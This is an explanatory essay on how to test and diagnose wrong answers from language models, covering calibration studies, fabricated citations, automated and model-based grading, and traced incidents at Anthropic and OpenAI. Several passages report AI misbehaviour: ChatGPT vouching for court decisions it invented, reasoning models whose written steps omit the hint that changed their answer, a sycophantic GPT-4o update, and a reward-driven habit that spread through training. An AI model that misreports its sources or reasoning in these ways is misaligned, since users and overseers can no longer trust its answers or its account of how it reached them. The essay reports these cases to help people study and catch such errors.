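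The "matched wording" rows in the table estimate what would happen if a model's wording always reflected its probability. Steyvers and colleagues got these figures by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the probability, not by running a separate trial. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, so the estimates are probably too favourable. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the improvement was smaller but remained, with a calibration error of 20.3 points and discrimination of 64.9%.

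Readers can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. In the exam part, participants also answered the questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy. The participants had no special training in the subjects, and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to an expert using a current chatbot.

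### What students think a hallucination is

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had encountered, how they recognised them and why they thought models produced them. Shoufan and Esmaeil counted comments rather than students, so students who made more comments could have more influence on the results.

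Of 96 comments about recognising hallucinations, 46% described some form of verification. The rest described impressions, such as that an answer "doesn't make sense". An impression can catch nonsense, but a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1930" sounds normal even if the date is wrong.

Most students attributed hallucination to the way models generate text, and over 40% of the comments of this type mentioned prediction from statistical patterns. Others thought of the model as a search engine that looks for the answer in a database and makes one up if it finds nothing. "Many" students held this idea according to the study's abstract, but only "some" did according to the detailed results, so it is unclear how common it was. Someone who holds it may expect a model to get any fact in its training data right, but a model can have learned a fact and still answer incorrectly when the question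 is asked in another form.

The students could report only the errors they had noticed. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an experiment in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex clinical cases. Reasoning errors in an unfamiliar subject are probably much more common than the students' comments suggest.

### Citations to things that do not exist

Nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about types of hallucination concerned wrong or invented sources. This share may be high partly because readers can easily find out that a cited paper doesn't exist. Some students also said they became suspicious when an answer had no sources, and an invented reference removes that warning sign without adding evidence.

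In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it answered yes.

Thirty percent of the students' comments about verification described checking with the same model, and the other 70% described checking against sources such as textbooks or lecture slides. Asking again in the same conversation is a weak test because any citation the model invented is still in its context.

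### Why written reasoning may not show how the model got its answer

A reader may also trust an answer because its reasoning looks sound. Shanahan compares a language model with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules of logic. Each line of the prover's output comes from a computation that mirrors the logical step, so the proof shows why the conclusion holds. A language model can write an equally tidy argument by continuing a pattern, with no guarantee that each step follows from the last.

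The explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could not show how the model reached its answer, because the researchers requested them afterwards. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. The researchers then told it to explain briefly why it was not sure. Because of that instruction, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and then named another option as correct.

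Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound too confident. Raters in post-training may prefer long, detailed explanations, which would teach models to write convincingly whether or not they are right. Or, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. Their experiments did not test either idea.

Reasoning models write their steps before the answer, so those steps can affect it, but they may still leave out something important. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and examined cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In most of those cases, the written reasoning argued for the option without mentioning the hint, so a reader would have seen no sign in it that the hint had changed the answer.

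*Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not lie about its reasoning. This is a goal for training, and a model could fall short of it without intending to mislead, because its written reasoning leaves out part of the computation. The written steps are still useful as an argument that a reader can check line by line. They are weaker evidence of what caused the answer, which a tester can study better by changing the prompt, for example by removing a suspected hint and asking again.

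### Marking by a fixed rule

Tests with thousands of questions usually rely on a program to mark the replies, and the program first has to find the answer in the text. In their study of addition, Bie and colleagues removed all commas from a reply, picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and passed the reply if that string matched exactly. They give examples for a sum of 1234:

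| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1,234 | Correct |
| Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999. | Correct |
| 1 234 | Wrong |
| 9991234000 | Wrong |

The second reply passes because the program compares every number in the text with the correct sum and keeps the best match. A person would mark it wrong, since its final answer is 9999. The third fails because the program reads "1 234" as two numbers, 1 and 234. Many countries use a space to separate thousands, so a person would probably accept it.

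Whether these grading mistakes matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Accepting replies that contain the right sum among others can only raise the scores, so it cannot have created the errors that Bie and colleagues found. Rejecting numbers written with spaces could exaggerate how much accuracy falls with length if models use spaces more often in longer numbers. A tester can check this by counting the failed replies that contain spaces.

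A marking rule can also make a model look erratic. One such rule made Gemma-2's scores on science questions vary widely with the wording of the instructions.

### Wrong answers in the key

Even a perfect marking rule misgrades responses when the reference answer is wrong. The answer key that gives 1987 for the bridge has this problem, as do some of the reference answers in TruthfulQA.

Errors in an answer key matter most when grading the best models. Suppose five of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have given at least three of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the test was in its training data or because it learned the same common errors. The less accurate model ranks higher. For a model that gets 40% of the questions right, the same five errors lower the score by about two points on average,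 which rarely changes the overall assessment.

Programming tests use automatic checks instead of an answer key. A check that requires a function name the task never mentions will reject working programs that use a different name. If the checks cover too few cases, they can pass a program that fails in use.

### Models as graders

A language model can compare answers by meaning, not only by wording. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each of GPT-4o mini's trivia answers meant the same as the stored answer. People also marked the 336 answers used in the experiment, and their marks matched GPT-4o's on 97% of them.

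Agreement on 97% of answers is good. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these questions right, so two markers who each passed 63% of the answers at random would agree only about 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). But the 3% disagreement still covers about ten of the 336 answers. If most of those disagreements favour one model, they could reverse another model's lead of two or three points. Steyvers and colleagues used the human marks for their main results.

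Their task was also easy, because the typical answer was only two words long. Marking a full page requires judging which claims matter and whether an error in one outweighs the rest. A model marking at that length may share some of human readers' weaknesses. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Saito and colleagues on "verbosity bias" in language models that choose the better of two replies. In the earlier research on sycophancy, a preference model scored persuasive falsehoods above bare corrections.

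A tester can check for such biases by changing something that should not affect the mark. Adding sentences that contain no new information should not change a reply's score. When a model compares two replies, swapping their order should not change the winner. If GPT-4o marks answers from both GPT-4o mini and another company's model, comparing a sample of its marks with human marks can show whether it marks GPT-4o mini more generously.

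### Checking the marking before blaming the model

A second person should mark a sample of the answers without seeing the first verdicts or the names of the models. Knowing the first verdict makes it easier to agree with it. In the student study, the second researcher saw the first researcher's codes and recorded only whether he agreed, which he did for 87 to 93% of them. Two people coding separately might well have agreed less often. When blind markers disagree, the marking rule may be unclear or the question may have more than one meaning.

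The tester should also read some of the failures in full. If 10% of the replies marked wrong are correct, a sample of 50 will contain about five of them. A sample of that size will miss a fault that affects 2% of the failures about 36% of the time (0.98^50). The tester should read some of the passes too, because a lenient rule passes some wrong replies, such as the one that settles on 9999.

When an answer cites a source, a reader can first check that the source exists by using a library catalogue, a court database or the publisher's site instead of the model. The reader can then check that the source contains the claim. One student described a summary of a real paper that included statistics missing from the paper. Finally, the reader can check that the claim answers the question they asked. A model could accurately cite a local history page for the year builders finished a bridge, and the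 reader could mistake that for the year it opened.

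## How can one find the stage at which an answer went wrong?

One can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone where the error arose. A wrong answer such as "1930" could come from a web page in the prompt, an unlucky random draw or a travel blog in the training text, and each of these needs a different repair. Each stage has its own tests, and their order matters because a tester who starts with the training data may spend days on an error that exists only in the answer key.

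### What to do before testing

The tester should first save the model's version, the settings, the full output and the exact prompt, including whatever the tester can see of the system prompt, earlier turns and fetched pages. Without this record, a tester who gets a different answer the next day can't tell whether the model or a fetched page changed, or whether the difference came from random sampling.

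The next step is to confirm that the answer is wrong. Two people should agree on what the question means and check the date in a source other than the model. If the answer key gives 1987 because its compiler looked up the present structure, changing the model will not help.

The other stages are worth testing only after that, one at a time. Rewording the question and repeating it unchanged come first, because anyone can do both in minutes. Tests of encoding and training need more access, and their results are hard to interpret while the wording or random sampling could still explain the error.

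### Eighty judgements of one question

Suppose a tester words the bridge question in four ways that mean the same thing and samples ten answers to each, every time in a new conversation. Two graders separately mark all 40 answers, which gives 80 judgements. The table shows four invented results. Each cell gives the number of answers out of ten that the first and second grader mark as right:

| Result | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Stage to suspect |
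|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 0 | Reading |
| One wording fails | 9 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 9 | Prompt |
| Failures scattered over samples | 6 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | Sampling |
| Failure everywhere | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Encoding, training data or generalisation |

When the graders disagree, one may be expecting 1931 and the other 1987. They need to settle this before anyone compares the wordings. When one wording fails, the model may be interpreting it differently from the others. For example, wording C might ask when the bridge "entered service", and the model might give the year construction finished.

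Wrong answers on only some runs of the same question suggest that the random draw of tokens decides the answer. But the probabilities used in the draw come from training and the prompt, so the model may also have learned the fact poorly. Repeating the question at temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable token at each step, shows whether it answers correctly without the random draw.

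With only ten samples per wording, scores can differ by chance. If the model has a 60% chance of being right under every wording, there is about a 20% chance that at least one wording gets three or fewer right answers. The chance that at least one gets one or none is below 1%. A score of 3 out of 10 is therefore a reason to take more samples, while 1 out of 10 is fairly strong evidence that the wording matters.

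### When every answer fails

If the model fails under every wording and in nearly every sample, three further tests can help to separate encoding, training data and generalisation.

One test is to respell the key string, here the bridge's name, with spaces or hyphens so that the tokeniser uses different tokens. If the answers improve, the original encoding may have been at fault. But respelling also changes the prompt, and the model may treat the new spelling as a different name or give the name more weight. As a control, the tester can respell another word in the question, such as the town's name. If that helps just as much, the tokens in the bridge's name were probably not the problem.

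Another test is to put the local history page in the prompt. If the answer changes to 1931, the model can use the fact when the prompt supplies it. The test doesn't show whether the model never learned the year or learned it but failed to recall it.

A smaller hint provides a little more evidence about memory. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens made the models less accurate, so the benefit did not come merely from being given a first token.

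But the hint also gives away part of the answer. If a tokeniser splits 1931 into "193" and "1", the first token leaves only ten possible years, and a model that had stored nothing about the bridge would guess right one time in ten. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected answer alone does not show that the model had stored the fact. They therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised some answers they could not produce.

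Calderon and colleagues' definitions of storage and recall make the difference between them look larger. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests with the original context, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four ordinary questions correctly. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²) but to recall only 41% (0.8⁴), even though all the tests were equally hard. The definitions can't easily explain why, in the leading models, rare facts were stored almost as often as popular ones but the gap in recall between rare and popular facts often exceeded 25 percentage points.

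If a model gives the wrong year and its training text is public, searching that text for the right year can help to show whether the fact was missing or the model failed to learn or recall it. But a search shows only what was available to learn, and a page with the wrong year may have had no effect on the answer.

### A repair that worked for another reason

Even a successful repair does not prove what caused the error. Sadi and colleagues showed this with 200 difficult factual questions and three post-trained models. They found 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

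When the researchers replaced the original wrong fact with a different wrong fact, this prevented later errors about as well as replacing it with the right one. The improvement after a correction therefore does not show that the models had learned the correct facts and went wrong later only because of the early mistake. Among the 97 answers that the models continued after both changes, 60.8% were free of later errors with the new wrong fact and 54.6% with the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The continuations were also about equally long, so the models had not avoided errors just by writing less.

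The repair therefore did not depend on the inserted fact being true. Changing the fact may have interrupted a chain in which one invented claim led to the next, or some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that happened to be less common after a new start. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Sadi and colleagues also asked the 111 questions again from scratch, and the models got only two right. The researchers conclude that the models did not know the facts. This evidence is weaker, because they had selected questions that the models had already answered wrongly. A model can also fail a direct question about a fact it has stored. Still, 72 of the 111 answers came from a model with only 7 billion parameters, which may well have lacked many obscure facts.

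### Two faults that matter only together

Changing one stage at a time can give the impression that each error has a single cause. Suppose a famous bridge elsewhere has the same name as the local one. The model's error rate might depend on both the training text and the prompt, as in this invented example:

| | Prompt names the town | Prompt leaves out the town |
|---|---|---|
| Training text has few pages about the famous bridge | 5% | 5% |
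| Training text has many pages about the famous bridge | 5% | 85% |

When both faults are present, adding the town to the prompt cuts the error rate from 85% to 5%, so the prompt seems responsible for 80 percentage points. Removing most of the pages about the famous bridge instead has the same effect, so the training text also seems responsible for 80 points. These add up to 160 points, although the error rate is only 85%. When neither fault is present, adding either one alone doesn't change the error rate.

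One could average the two starting points and assign 40 points to each fault. The shares then add up, but the split is only a convention. Either repair alone would still remove all 80 points, so the choice between them should depend on effort and side effects. Adding the town takes little effort but helps only the person who does it.

One fault can also hide another. Suppose a fetched page wrongly gives 1930 and the training text also favours 1930. The answer stays the same if a tester removes only the page, because the model has learned that year, or corrects only the training text, because the model copies the page. A tester who made only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. When no single change helps, changing two stages at once is worthwhile, although six stages make 15 pairs to test.

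The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have been a real case of interaction between changes. According to OpenAI, each change in the update, including those to memory and the freshness of the data, had looked beneficial on its own. Testing every combination of just three changes would require eight versions of the model.

### What surveys and experiments can attribute

Surveys of a model's whole life cycle help identify possible causes of a wrong answer, but they cannot establish how much each one contributes. Lamba and colleagues found 157 candidate publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 30. They list ten causes across data, training and inference, each with a trigger and a typical result, such as ambiguous prompts that lead to inconsistent answers. They excluded 58 publications because they could not get the full text, so the selection depends partly on access. Their table usually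 cites one representative study for each cause, which can show that the cause is plausible but not how common it is.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, sort the causes of hallucinations into three groups, which are model, data and context. They say the scheme is not meant to assign one definite cause to each error. A warning sign, such as disagreement between repeated answers, suggests a likely group of causes and a repair to try. If the error persists, the system tries another group or sends the case to a person. They claim fewer hallucinations in their example, which extracts data from financial documents, but give no measurements.

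The two surveys also emphasise different risks in sampling. Lamba and colleagues warn that low temperatures can reinforce errors, while Pesaranghader and Li warn that high temperatures produce more of them. Both can happen, so a tester can't learn from a list of causes whether to raise or lower the temperature for a particular question.

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) tries to measure how much prompts and models each contribute to hallucinations. Its "prompt sensitivity" is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts. If four prompts give rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the mean is 25% and the sensitivity is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15)/4 = 0.10. "Model variability" similarly compares different models on the same prompt.

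A score counts as high if it is above the median of the models tested, which was 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. About half the models will therefore count as highly sensitive to prompts, however small the differences are. A model that hallucinated 90% of the time under every prompt would have a sensitivity of zero. If all the other models did equally badly, its variability would be zero too, and its errors would go into the "unclassified" group. The scores can help a developer decide whether better prompts are worth trying, but they are average rates and can't show what caused a particular wrong answer.

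The other experiment by Sadi and colleagues tested whether a model's design matters. Attention models repeated false statements from the prompt more often than Mamba models trained on the same data. To check whether the gap arose merely because one model knew more, the researchers kept only long texts and facts that both models in a pair knew. In the largest pair, the attention model still repeated the false statement in 264 of 279 tests, and the Mamba model did so in 210.

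This is good evidence that design affects how often an error in the prompt reaches the answer. It does not show that design matters more than data, because the researchers never varied the training data. The two kinds of model also differ in more than attention. When given no text to rely on, the 2.8-billion-parameter models each answered only 3 of 200 difficult questions correctly. That is consistent with design having no effect on recall, but with scores so close to zero, the test would probably have missed any effect.

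### Who can run which test

The evidence available depends on access to the model. The table gives the usual situation, though services differ:

| Test | User of a chatbot | Developer calling a hosted model | Laboratory with weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark again, reword and repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See the whole prompt | Rarely | Mostly | Yes |
| Fix the model version and temperature | Rarely | Often | Yes |
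| Read token probabilities | No | Sometimes, for the likeliest tokens | Yes |
| Supply the first token of the answer | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Encode the same string differently | Only by respelling it | Usually only by respelling it | Yes |
| Examine the model's layers | No | No | Yes |
| Search the training text or train again without a document | No | No | Yes |

People who download an open-weight model can run most of the laboratory's tests, but they can't search the training text unless the developer has released it. When a service hides token probabilities, Pesaranghader and Li suggest estimating them from repeated samples. Having a separate open model calculate how probable the answer is takes less computation, but this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that gave the answer.

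A developer can also put the same question directly to the chatbot's underlying model, with the same settings, which a chatbot user cannot easily do. If the model answers correctly when called directly but the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the fault is probably in the chatbot's system prompt or other software.

### Faults that teams have traced

Even a company with full access to its own systems can take weeks to find a fault. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude had become worse at programming. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic quickly established that its service for developers was unaffected, which suggested that the model itself was not at fault.

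On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to limit most final replies to 100 words and the text between actions to 25.

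These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit. It says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so its effect might have been different in another prompt. The company had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

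OpenAI traced one unwanted habit back to training. Its report *Where the goblins came from* describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. This was a habit of style, not a factual error, but the company had to trace it in much the same way. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent with that personality as without it, which was a strong clue to the habit's source.

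OpenAI then found that one reward used in training the personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to otherwise similar answers that didn't. A third of the mentions came from outside the personality, so the habit had spread. OpenAI explained, Gizmodo reports, that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.
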